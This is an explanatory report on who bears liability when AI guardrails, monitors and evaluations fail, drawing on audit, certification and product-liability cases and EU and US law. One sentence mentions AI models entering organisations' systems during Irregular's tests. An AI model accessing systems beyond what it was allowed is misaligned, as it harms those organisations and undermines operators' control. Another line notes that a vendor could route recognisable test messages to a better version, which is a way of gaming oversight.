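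In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers to look for identical work across a firm's SOC 2 reports. When the firm's timelines look unreasonable or there are other signs of risk, reviewers may compare several reports, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably class the work as "nonconforming", meaning it breaches professional standards. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), the firm may then have to change its procedures or let an outsider check its finished work. The article does not name Delve or any audit firm. State boards of accountancy, which license CPAs, can impose heavier penalties.

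In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver, an accountant, doubts that anyone is clearly responsible for checking reports that private companies use to win business. Oliver draws a comparison with BF Borgers, an audit firm accused of fabricating paperwork behind more than 1,500 filings with the SEC. In 2024 the SEC made the firm and its owner pay $14 million and barred them from practising before it. The SEC could do this because the firm's clients reported to it, but most startups with a SOC 2 report do not report to the SEC.

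Fraud can be a crime whoever the victim is. Neither IANS's account of the allegations nor ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), an unofficial site that covered the related lawsuits in April, mentions a criminal investigation of Delve. The legal action against Delve that ComplianceHub.Wiki describes is a civil claim that arose from malware.

### LiteLLM and the cause of a breach

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a program that passes an application's requests to models from different companies. Its maker, BerriAI, had obtained through Delve a SOC 2 report and a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. In late March 2026, attackers used BerriAI's publishing credentials to release two versions of LiteLLM containing malware that stole passwords and access keys. They reportedly got in through a compromised vulnerability scanner, a tool that searches software for known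 weaknesses.

The infected versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but thousands of systems downloaded them. One victim was Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI developers. In *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, a proposed class action in a federal court in Texas, the plaintiffs are suing Mercor, Delve and BerriAI over the exposure of personal data. They allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports. DeepDelver's analysis included exactly 494 SOC 2 reports, so the plaintiffs are probably repeating its accusation rather than confirming it independently.

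Mercor faced at least seven class actions within weeks, according to a news report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. No court had found any of the defendants liable as of April, when ComplianceHub.Wiki described the Texas case.

Even if both of BerriAI's certificates were worthless, that would not show that Delve caused the theft. The plaintiffs could try to prove that an honest audit would have prevented it. For that to be true, the auditor would have had to test how BerriAI protected its publishing credentials and find a weakness. BerriAI would have had to fix the weakness before March, and the fix would have had to stop this particular attack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of these four steps had a 70% chance, given the ones before it. The chance of all four would be 0.7^4, or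 about 24%, so an honest audit would probably not have prevented the theft even though each step was likely.

The plaintiffs might instead argue that Mercor would not have used LiteLLM if LiteLLM had lacked the certificates. ComplianceHub.Wiki states that Mercor relied on them. But LiteLLM is open-source software, which a programmer can install without asking for a security report. Mercor's internal records would show whether anyone looked at the certificates before the company began using LiteLLM.

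The strongest evidence against a certifier would be a control that the report described as working but that did not exist, and that would have kept the attackers out. ComplianceHub.Wiki's account identifies no such control. The complaint treats BerriAI's decision to get new certificates through Vanta, a competitor of Delve, as an admission that the old ones were inadequate. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, BerriAI's chief executive, Dholakia, says only that the company is seeking recertification and independent auditors. A company with adequate certificates might have done the same to reassure its customers.

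### Two attempts to make Trustwave pay

Trustwave, a US security company, assessed businesses against the payment card industry's security standard. In late 2013, hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target. Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued Target and Trustwave in March 2014 for the cost of replacing cards and refunding customers. The banks alleged that Trustwave monitored Target's network and had found no weaknesses in a September 2013 scan.

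Trustwave's chief executive replied that Target had not outsourced its data security to the company and that Trustwave did not monitor Target's network. The banks withdrew the suit within about a week. They had no contract with Trustwave and had sued it before they could see what it had agreed to do. Target, whose responsibility was easier to establish, later settled with banks for about $39 million.

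Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor that Trustwave had certified, disclosed a huge theft of card data in January 2009. Two of its insurers, Lexington and Beazley, paid it $30 million and sued Trustwave for that amount in 2018. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over its customer's rights, so Lexington and Beazley could rely on Heartland's contract with Trustwave, but they also took over the weaknesses of Heartland's position, including the nine years that had passed. Trustwave asked a Delaware court to declare that it owed them nothing. No published judgment holds Trustwave liable for either breach.

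Security assessors can also argue that a client's systems may have changed after the assessment. In 2009 Visa's risk chief, Ellen Richey, said that no hacked company had yet been found compliant with the card standard at the time of the breach. An assessor can accept that and still argue that its client was compliant on the day of the visit. An AI evaluator could make the same argument about a guardrail that the vendor has since updated, and the claimant would need a copy of the earlier version to rebut it.

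### Websites that paid for a seal of trust

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman studied whether websites certified by TRUSTe were safer than other popular sites. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier at the time, sold seals to sites that met its privacy requirements. Edelman used automated tests that looked for problems such as spyware and junk email. About 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the others.

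Edelman argues that dishonest sites gain more from a seal than sites people already trust, so more of them apply. Strict checks would keep them out, but TRUSTe's were weak. Sites certified by a stricter competitor, BBBOnline, were slightly safer than average. A visitor who took TRUSTe's seal as a sign of general honesty would have been misled, although TRUSTe could fairly object that its seal covered privacy policies and that the tests measured other kinds of misconduct.

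In 2014 the FTC acted against TRUSTe for a failure that was much easier to prove. TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified site each year, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting how it certified sites. The FTC did not have to show that any site was dishonest or that any visitor had lost money, and visitors received no compensation. An AI evaluator that promises to retest a guardrail after every update would make itself accountable in the same way, because anyone with its records could count the missing tests.

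### When a certifier's mistake injures someone

Courts are less protective of certifiers when people suffer physical injuries. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* has a separate rule for careless safety services. Under section 324A, someone who provides a service to another party, and should recognise that it is necessary to protect third persons or their property, can be liable to those persons for physical harm if the service is careless. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

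- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The provider had taken on a duty that its customer owed to the injured person.
- The harm happened because the customer or the injured person relied on the service.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a man was injured when a fire extinguisher exploded. Underwriters' Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, had approved the design. It had no contract with the injured man and asked a federal court in Delaware to end the claim against it. The court refused, reasoning that a tester could owe a duty of care to people its approval was supposed to protect. The court did not decide whether Underwriters' Laboratories had been careless.

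A certifier lost after a full trial in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks*. The association set standards for blood banks, inspected them and accredited them. In 1984, a patient contracted HIV from a transfusion while the association was advising against a test that could have screened out some infected donors. A jury assigned the association 30% of the fault, which made its share $405,000, and New Jersey's highest court upheld the verdict in 1996.

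Section 324A could help a patient in the telehealth example. Suppose an evaluator carelessly confirmed that the guardrail caught 98% of emergencies, and the company launched its assistant because of the report. If the guardrail then missed a patient's heart attack, the patient would not need to have read the report, because the company's reliance on it is enough. The Mercor plaintiffs could not easily use the same rule, since the theft of personal data is not physical harm.

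The patient would still have to prove causation. This is harder against an evaluator than against the guardrail's vendor, because the patient must also show that an accurate report would have led the company to use a better tool. If a better tool had a 48% to 78% chance of preventing the injury, and an accurate report had an 80% chance of leading the company to use one, the chance that an accurate report would have prevented the injury is between 38% and 63%, so the claim could easily fail.

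### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

A French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and the company collapsed. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received its implants. PIP's insurance covered only harm in France, a limit that the EU's Court of Justice found compatible with EU law in 2020. Many women therefore sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the German testing company that had served as PIP's notified body.

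TÜV had approved PIP's quality system and inspected the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial gel. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

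In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), Germany's highest civil court asked the EU court what a notified body had to do. The EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps to investigate if they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. It also held that the assessment was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined whether a patient could claim damages for a careless one.

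Schmitt lost in Germany that June because the courts had found no warning sign that should have made TÜV suspicious. But in February 2020, in another PIP case, the same German court ruled that medical device law could entitle patients to damages from a careless notified body. It sent the case back to an appeal court in Nuremberg to examine the facts.

French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held it liable to more than 1,600 women, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. In January 2017 the Toulon court ruled against TÜV again, in a different case, and ordered it to pay about 20,000 women €3,000 each as an advance on their compensation. France's highest civil court overturned the Aix decision in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal reheard that case and found TÜV negligent in May 2021. TÜV maintained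 throughout that it was itself a victim of PIP's fraud.

Schmitt's defeat differs from the Paris judgment mainly because the courts judged TÜV's inspections differently. Both courts accepted that a certifier might owe patients a duty. Showing that the product was dangerous may therefore not be enough, and a claimant has a much better chance if they can point to a record that should have worried the inspector.

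The EU has since made the inspections stricter. Under the medical device rules it adopted in 2017, a notified body must visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their products. Unannounced testing would matter even more for a guardrail that runs on its vendor's servers, because a vendor that recognised an assessor's test messages could send them to a better version than its customers use. The assessor should therefore test through an ordinary customer's account.

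## Injury claims made directly against the tool's maker

A patient injured after a missed emergency has no contract with the guardrail's vendor. From 9 December 2026, EU law lets such a patient sue the vendor without proving that it was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for injuries that their defective products cause, and it counts software as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product.

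The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the directive's coverage from products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026" to those placed on the market after 8 December, so products first sold on the 9th are included. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. Software counts as newly marketed when an update changes it substantially, so a guardrail first sold in 2025 could come under the directive after a major retraining.

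Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), so at least four of the 27 have finished. Slovakia and the Netherlands, which had bills in parliament in August, may have finished since. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient cannot enforce the directive directly against a company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can.

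### Product, component or related service

Under the directive, a guardrail can be a product, a component or a related service. Software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so a guardrail that runs on the vendor's servers is a product too. It becomes a component when someone connects it to another product, such as the telehealth assistant. It may also be a "related service", a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The directive treats related services as components, so the vendor gains little by calling its guardrail a service.

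If the telehealth company built the assistant and chose the guardrail, the company is liable as the assistant's manufacturer, even if it built the assistant only for its own use, and the vendor is liable as the manufacturer of a component. If the company licensed a finished assistant and added the guardrail later, it may not be a manufacturer unless it put its name on the assistant or substantially modified it. The patient could still sue the vendor, because the guardrail is a product in its own right. The assistant's developer would not be responsible for the guardrail merely because it had made it technically possible to connect the two.

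Information is not a product under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which could hinder claims about chatbots. In the *Krone* case, an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that the newspaper was not a defective product. Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, concludes that a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice is also outside the directive, even if it harms someone's health.

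A patient whom the assistant told to lie down and rest should therefore base the claim on the missing alert, not on the advice. The directive itself gives the smoke alarm, which only warns people, as an example of a product. That counts against the reply a vendor could make, that "not an emergency" is information too. A guardrail is arguably even less like a newspaper than a smoke alarm is, because nobody reads its verdict, which only determines whether the conversation goes to a nurse.

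### When an imperfect detector is defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the law requires or that the public at large, rather than a particular buyer, is entitled to expect. If a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" fails to do so, a court must also take that failure into account.

A missed emergency probably does not prove by itself that a guardrail is defective. On a strict reading it would, and the vendor would be liable even if the guardrail caught 98% of emergencies as advertised. But the failure is one of several circumstances the court has to weigh, and no detector catches everything. The directive also states that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

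A more plausible reading is that a guardrail is defective if it misses clearly more emergencies than people are entitled to expect. The EU court took a similar approach to pacemakers in the 2015 *Boston Scientific* case. It held that each device in a series with an abnormally high risk of failure can count as defective without proof that the device itself is faulty. The new directive's introduction keeps that principle, which suits software well because every customer on the same version runs the same detector.

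The advertised 98% is relevant as part of how the vendor presented the product. But the vendor can't escape liability by advertising less, because under the directive a warning does not make an otherwise unsafe product safe. The vendor also can't rely on a rate measured on unusually clear messages, because a court must consider foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users.

What the patient wrote could matter more than either percentage. If a guardrail misses "crushing pain in my chest and down my left arm", the malfunction may be so obvious that the court presumes a defect, but missing a vague complaint of tiredness may be no worse than the public should expect.

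The choice between these readings also affects causation. If the defect is the single missed alert, the only remaining question is whether the nurse would have prevented the injury. If it is the excess miss rate, a guardrail without the defect might have missed this patient too, which in the telehealth example lowers the chance of avoiding the injury from 80% to between 48% and 78%.

### Who can claim, and for what

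Only natural persons can claim, though an insurer that has paid the patient may take over the claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The directive does not cover pure economic loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. The telehealth company cannot use it to recover its own losses from the vendor, nor could a bank whose monitor missed suspicious payments. A job applicant rejected by biased software or a person whose data leaked through a security guardrail would need a different law. Most current guardrails guard against these harms, so the directive mainly concerns tools used in healthcare, machinery, vehicles and other settings where a failure can injure someone.

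The organisations whose systems AI models entered during Irregular's tests could not claim either, because they are not natural persons.

### Help with evidence

The patient normally has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them. A patient who cannot see the guardrail's logs would struggle with the last two, so the directive helps in several ways:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order may require new documents, such as a compilation of the vendor's test results. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes a defect.
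- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, inadequate accuracy or missing logs could have this effect.
- If the defect is established and typically causes this kind of harm, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

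The presumption of causation could decide the telehealth case because it would put the burden of proof on the vendor. The vendor would have to show that a guardrail with a 98% catch rate would have missed the same conversation, which it is much better placed than the patient to test.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, and courts must protect trade secrets. Wagner also points out that the right to disclosure applies only once a lawsuit has begun, and only against the defendant. A patient who sues only the telehealth company may therefore never see the vendor's test results. Suing both companies would give the patient access to both sets of records, but the patient first has to find out that the guardrail exists.

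### Defences and the open-source exclusion

Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. They cannot use this defense if the defect comes from software or an update within their control. A vendor that silently retrained its guardrail and made it worse would be liable for the result.

A component maker has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the larger product or to the integrator's instructions. If the telehealth company had told the vendor to make the guardrail less sensitive to reduce false alarms, the vendor could rely on that instruction. Under the directive, the vendor could not reduce its liability to the patient by blaming a third party's mistake, such as the nurse's slow response. Its liability could be reduced if the patient was also at fault, for example by ignoring clear advice to call an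 ambulance.

The "development risk" defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. It would not help a vendor that could have found the tool's shortfall by testing 1,000 invented emergencies. Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years where a manufacturer succeeded with this defence. Reed Smith notes that Finland excludes it altogether.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its own product, the company is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it. It is less clear whether the directive applies to a free model released by a business, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, since a free product can still be part of a commercial activity. Januschewsky, who develops software but is not a lawyer, suspects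 that the business connection would matter more than the model being free.

### Whether an evaluation report is covered

A one-off evaluation report is probably outside the directive, because the report is information and the work behind it is a service. If an evaluator carelessly confirms the 98% catch rate and a patient is later hurt, the patient would have to sue under national negligence law, as women did when they sued TÜV Rheinland over their breast implants.

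An evaluator could be more exposed to injury claims if it sells software. A program that tests a guardrail after every update and automatically takes failing versions out of service does more than provide information. If it leaves a dangerous version running, an injured patient could argue that the program is itself a defective safety product. It would be much harder to hold an evaluator liable for the same mistake in a PDF report, even if it led to the same injury.

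### One patient with a €300,000 injury

Suppose the telehealth company built the assistant, and a court finds that the guardrail was defective and caused a patient's €300,000 injury. The company and the vendor are jointly and severally liable, which means the patient can collect the full amount from either, but only once. The vendor's €60,000 liability cap does not bind the patient, because under the directive neither a contract nor national law can limit a company's liability to an injured person.

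Whichever company pays can then seek to recover money from the other under national law, usually according to their shares of responsibility. If the court assigns 70% to the vendor and 30% to the telehealth company, which never tested the guardrail, the amount each finally pays still depends on their contract and on whom the patient chose to sue.

| Contract between the companies | Final cost if the telehealth company pays the patient | Final cost if the vendor pays the patient |
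|---|---|---|
| No limit on recourse | Company €90,000, vendor €210,000 | Company €90,000, vendor €210,000 |
| Valid €60,000 cap on what the vendor owes the company | Company €240,000, vendor €60,000 | Company €90,000, vendor €210,000 |
| Company waives recourse | Company €300,000, vendor nothing | Company €90,000, vendor €210,000 |

The right-hand column assumes that the company has not promised to reimburse the vendor for patients' claims. A promise like the one in AWS's agreement could put the whole cost on the company in every case.

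The directive expressly permits the waiver in the last row if the software maker was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. The stated aim is to support innovation by small software firms, and the patient loses nothing because the integrator remains liable. But the telehealth company would pay for a fault it cannot repair. If there were one extra injury a year, the right it gives up would be worth about €210,000 a year, three and a half times the vendor's fee.

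A startup must count its parent company's staff and turnover toward the size limit. Guardrails AI, for example, would have to count Harvey's for software it places on the market after the acquisition. The size limit may not stop larger vendors from asking for a waiver. According to Wagner, the German government left the rule out of its bill because companies can already give up recourse under general freedom of contract. But Wagner warned that a waiver in a vendor's standard terms might fail the fairness test in German law, and advised parliament to clarify this.

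Direct claims could also restore some of the incentive that the liability cap removes. With 20 similar customers, the vendor could face claims for the full €6 million or so of injuries that its excess misses cause each year. Claims of that size would soon make it insolvent, since its income from those customers is only €1.2 million. However, patients will often prefer to sue the company whose app they used, because they know it and it may have more money.

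### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for negligence under national law. It could have helped with losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as discrimination. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes how claimants would have gained access to documentation about high-risk AI systems. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes a presumption of causality for claimants who could show that the defendant broke a relevant law, that this negligence was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, and that the output, or the lack of one, caused the harm.

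A missing alert is a lack of output, so the presumption would have suited monitors and guardrails. It would have added little for the telehealth patient, who already has similar help. A person wrongly refused a loan after a bias monitor failed would have gained more, but would still have needed a national law that compensates that kind of loss.

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Wagner thinks the withdrawal was right but would give claimants access to evidence in all civil cases, not just those involving AI.

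Members of the European Parliament argued over reviving the idea in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants the law to cover testing and development too. Such a law could apply to incidents that the Product Liability Directive does not cover, such as those in Irregular's test environment.

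### American courts and the meaning of "product"

In the US, product liability is mainly state law. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) quotes the usual three categories of defect: manufacturing mistakes, defective design, and inadequate instructions or warnings. A claim that a guardrail misses too many emergencies would normally be a design defect claim, and in many states the patient would have to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. An earlier version that caught more emergencies would be good evidence of this.

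First, the patient would have to persuade the court that the guardrail is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind a risk score that New Jersey judges used to decide whether to release defendants before trial. She alleged that the score had contributed to the release of a man who then murdered her son. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law, because information and recommendations are not tangible property or anything close to it. The case is an unhelpful precedent for patients because the tool had allegedly failed to identify a danger, although the ruling is not binding in later cases.

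*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is more helpful to claimants. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also let the mother sue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the reasoning.

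*Garcia* concerned safeguards that an app's developer had allegedly left out. Neither *Garcia* nor *Rodgers* involved a guardrail bought from a vendor, but a patient could use *Garcia* to argue that a guardrail is a component whose design can be defective. The vendor would cite *Rodgers* and describe the guardrail's output as a recommendation. The patient would reply that in *Rodgers* a New Jersey judge read the score and made the decision, while nobody reviewed the guardrail's output before it left the patient without a nurse.

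### Treating the vendor as its customer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* rests on a different theory of vendor liability. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and never got one. He alleges the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to Workday. In May 2025, she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

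Workday's software screens people rather than overseeing an AI, so the case only suggests how a court might reason about oversight tools. The telehealth company similarly lets the guardrail decide which patients a nurse sees. But US employment discrimination laws expressly cover an employer's agents, so a patient would need another legal basis for holding the vendor to the company's duty. Section 324A's rule on careless safety services is a more natural basis. Judge Lin also distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of software that merely applies an employer's own criteria. That distinction would favour a vendor whose filter only looks for words the customer chose.

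### Bills in Congress and the states

Two federal bills would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. It would probably cover a guardrail built on a trained model. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish certain information about it. That protection would be a poor fit for the telehealth guardrail, because the guardrail fails before any professional sees the conversation. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

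Since January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute covers AI systems in general, so it applies to both a guardrail vendor and its customer. Each can still argue that the other was at fault, or that the patient would have been injured anyway.

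## Deciding in advance who should bear the loss

Courts divide a loss between a deployer and a vendor after someone is hurt. Legislators, or the two companies in their contract, can decide beforehand how to divide it. They can leave the loss with the deployer, make the vendor pay if it was at fault or regardless of fault, split the loss, or cap the vendor's share and insure it. The choice also determines whether anyone has a reason to improve the tool before the next injury.

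### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Suppose the vendor in the telehealth example could raise its guardrail's catch rate from 95% to 98% by retraining it on this company's conversations, at a cost of €200,000 a year. The 60 fewer misses would prevent about one injury a year and so avoid €300,000 in losses, for a net gain of €100,000. Only the vendor can make this improvement, and it will do so unprompted only if the vendor itself saves more than €200,000 a year. The figures below assume that every valid claim succeeds and that the vendor can pay.

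| Rule | Vendor's yearly saving if it improves the tool | Company's yearly saving | Does the vendor improve it unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company bears the whole loss | Nothing | €300,000 | No |
| Vendor pays for misses beyond the 2% it advertised (fault) | €300,000 | Nothing | Yes |
| Vendor pays for every miss (strict liability) | €300,000 | Nothing | Yes |
| Equal shares of every loss | €150,000 | €150,000 | No |
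| Fault, with a €60,000 cap | About €38,000 | About €262,000 | No |

With the cap, the vendor saves only its average payment of about €38,000, and never more than €60,000 in a year. If the two companies split the loss equally, neither would save enough to pay for the improvement alone. For the vendor to do so, its share of the loss would have to exceed two thirds. At 70% it would save €210,000, which barely covers the improvement.

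The table leaves out a drawback of strict liability, which is that it gives the company no financial reason to take precautions of its own. Suppose that displaying an emergency phone number more prominently would cost the company €10,000 a year and prevent a tenth of the injuries that remain at a 98% catch rate, reducing losses by €20,000. If the vendor paid for every injury, the company would save nothing by changing the display. Under the fault rule, the company would make the change because it still bears the loss from the 40 misses it accepted. The fault rule gives both the vendor and the company the right incentive if a court can tell what catch rate the vendor should have achieved and whether it did.

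In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test, asking which party can better compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the result. Here the vendor knows what retraining costs, and the company knows how many patients it has and how badly a miss can hurt them. The vendor would learn the cost of its misses from claims against it, but leaving the loss with the company would not reveal the catch rate to anyone.

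### What the company would pay for

A company that bears the whole loss should be willing to pay up to €300,000 a year extra for a guardrail that really catches 98%. The vendor needs only €200,000, so both would gain from a price in between. If the company could verify the catch rate for free, it would buy the improvement and the legal rule would matter much less.

Verification is expensive, however. Reading enough unflagged conversations would take more than 3,300 hours, which at any wage above €30 an hour would cost more than the €100,000 gained from the improvement. Testing with invented emergencies is cheaper but may make the guardrail look better than it is. A company that cannot tell whether a guardrail is better has little reason to pay extra for it, so an honest vendor has little reason to improve it.

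Choi (1998), in *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers*, proposed that certifiers could make such promises credible by choosing their own level of screening accuracy, declaring it to the government and accepting penalties for falling short. In a guardrail contract, a warranty tied to secret test cases would serve the same purpose. The parties would agree on what counts as fault before anyone was hurt, though the warranty would cover only the kinds of conversation in the test.

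### Vendors that cannot pay

Liability has less effect on a company with little to lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls a party judgment proof if it cannot pay in full what it legally owes. Suppose the vendor has €250,000 to meet this customer's claims. Under strict liability, a single injury would take all of it. Improving the guardrail would cut the yearly chance of at least one injury from 81% to 49%. This would save the vendor about €81,000 on average, so it would not spend €200,000 on the improvement.

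Under strict liability, the vendor would need about €590,000 at risk for the improvement to be worthwhile. Under the fault rule it would need only about €340,000, because a vendor that reaches 98% owes nothing, whereas under strict liability it could still lose its assets because of the remaining misses. A legislator that expects small vendors to dominate the market therefore has a reason to prefer the fault rule.

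Driving those vendors out would also cause harm. Even at 95%, the guardrail catches 1,900 emergencies a year that would otherwise go unnoticed. Without it, if these emergencies caused injuries at the same rate as the ones it misses, the harm would come to about €9.5 million. A rule that removed an imperfect guardrail but left the assistant running would do much more damage than the vendor's shortfall.

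### Where to set a cap

After a wave of American accounting scandals, Partnoy and another law professor, John Coffee, both wanted auditors to pay for false accounts regardless of fault, up to a limit. Coffee would have set the limit at a multiple, such as ten, of the highest annual revenue the auditor had recently received from the client. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, preferred a percentage of what the client had to pay, with a legal minimum that the parties could raise by contract.

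In the telehealth example, Coffee's limit of ten times the vendor's fee would cap its liability at €600,000. Under strict liability with that cap, improving the guardrail would save the vendor about €204,000 a year, slightly more than the improvement would cost. If the vendor were instead liable for only 5% of the loss, the improvement would save it just €15,000 a year, too little to cover the cost.

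But Partnoy mainly objected that a limit based on revenue ignores the size of the harm. If each injury cost €3 million instead of €300,000, the improvement would prevent €3 million of harm a year. The vendor's saving would fall slightly, to about €195,000, because one injury would now exhaust the cap. The vendor would no longer make the improvement, even though it had become ten times as valuable. Coffee worried more about bankruptcies, since paying a percentage of an enormous loss could destroy an audit firm. Partnoy answered that settlements were usually much smaller than the fall in a company's share price.

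The number of customers can also reverse the result. Suppose retraining still costs €200,000 but improves the guardrail for every customer, and each customer is like the telehealth company and has a €60,000 cap under the fault rule.

| Customers | Harm avoided each year | Vendor's average saving | Does the vendor improve the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €300,000 | €38,000 | No |
| 5 | €1.5 million | €191,000 | No |
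| 6 | €1.8 million | €229,000 | Yes |
| 20 | €6 million | €762,000 | Yes |

A low cap is therefore less harmful when a fault affects many customers and is cheap to repair. It is most harmful for problems specific to one customer, such as a guardrail that performs poorly for a particular group of patients.

These savings disappear if customers do not notice the misses. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish caps on liability from proportional reductions, which arise when an injurer sometimes escapes a claim. If the 20 customers brought only a quarter of the claims they could, the vendor's saving would fall to about €190,000 and it would keep the old guardrail. Requiring vendors and deployers to keep logs could then improve safety as much as raising the cap.

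According to *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), Germany raised the cap on auditors' liability to the companies they audit after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in an accounting scandal. It also removed the cap for gross negligence, but did not give investors a new right to sue. A legislator could similarly cap guardrail vendors' liability for ordinary mistakes, but not for a release that nobody tested.

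### When the vendor is an evaluator

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who did not commit or profit from misconduct but could have stopped it. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. A notified body fits this definition well, because it can refuse a certificate that a manufacturer needs. An evaluator whose report is optional has less power. A guardrail vendor hardly fits, because its mistake is usually a direct cause of the accident and withdrawing the guardrail would not stop the assistant.

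Strict liability can worsen the mix of clients who buy evaluators' services. Hamdani (2003) argues in *Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers will raise their prices to cover the risk, and that the increase may drive away only the law-abiding clients.

Suppose an evaluator certifies five careful vendors and five careless ones but cannot tell them apart. It expects to pay €10,000 a year in claims for each careful vendor and €90,000 for each careless one, so it adds €50,000 to everyone's fee. A careful vendor leaves if it could sell its product almost as well without a certificate. If all five leave, the evaluator has to add €90,000 to each remaining vendor's fee. The careless vendors may stay, because few customers would trust them without a certificate.

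Hamdani also recognises that liability gives the evaluator a good reason to examine its clients more closely. If it can then identify the careless vendors, it can refuse them or charge them more. Strict liability therefore works best for an evaluator that can see much of the product, and worst for one that gets a few days' access and a prepared test environment. It could also lead evaluators to stop cooperating, as rating agencies did in 2010.

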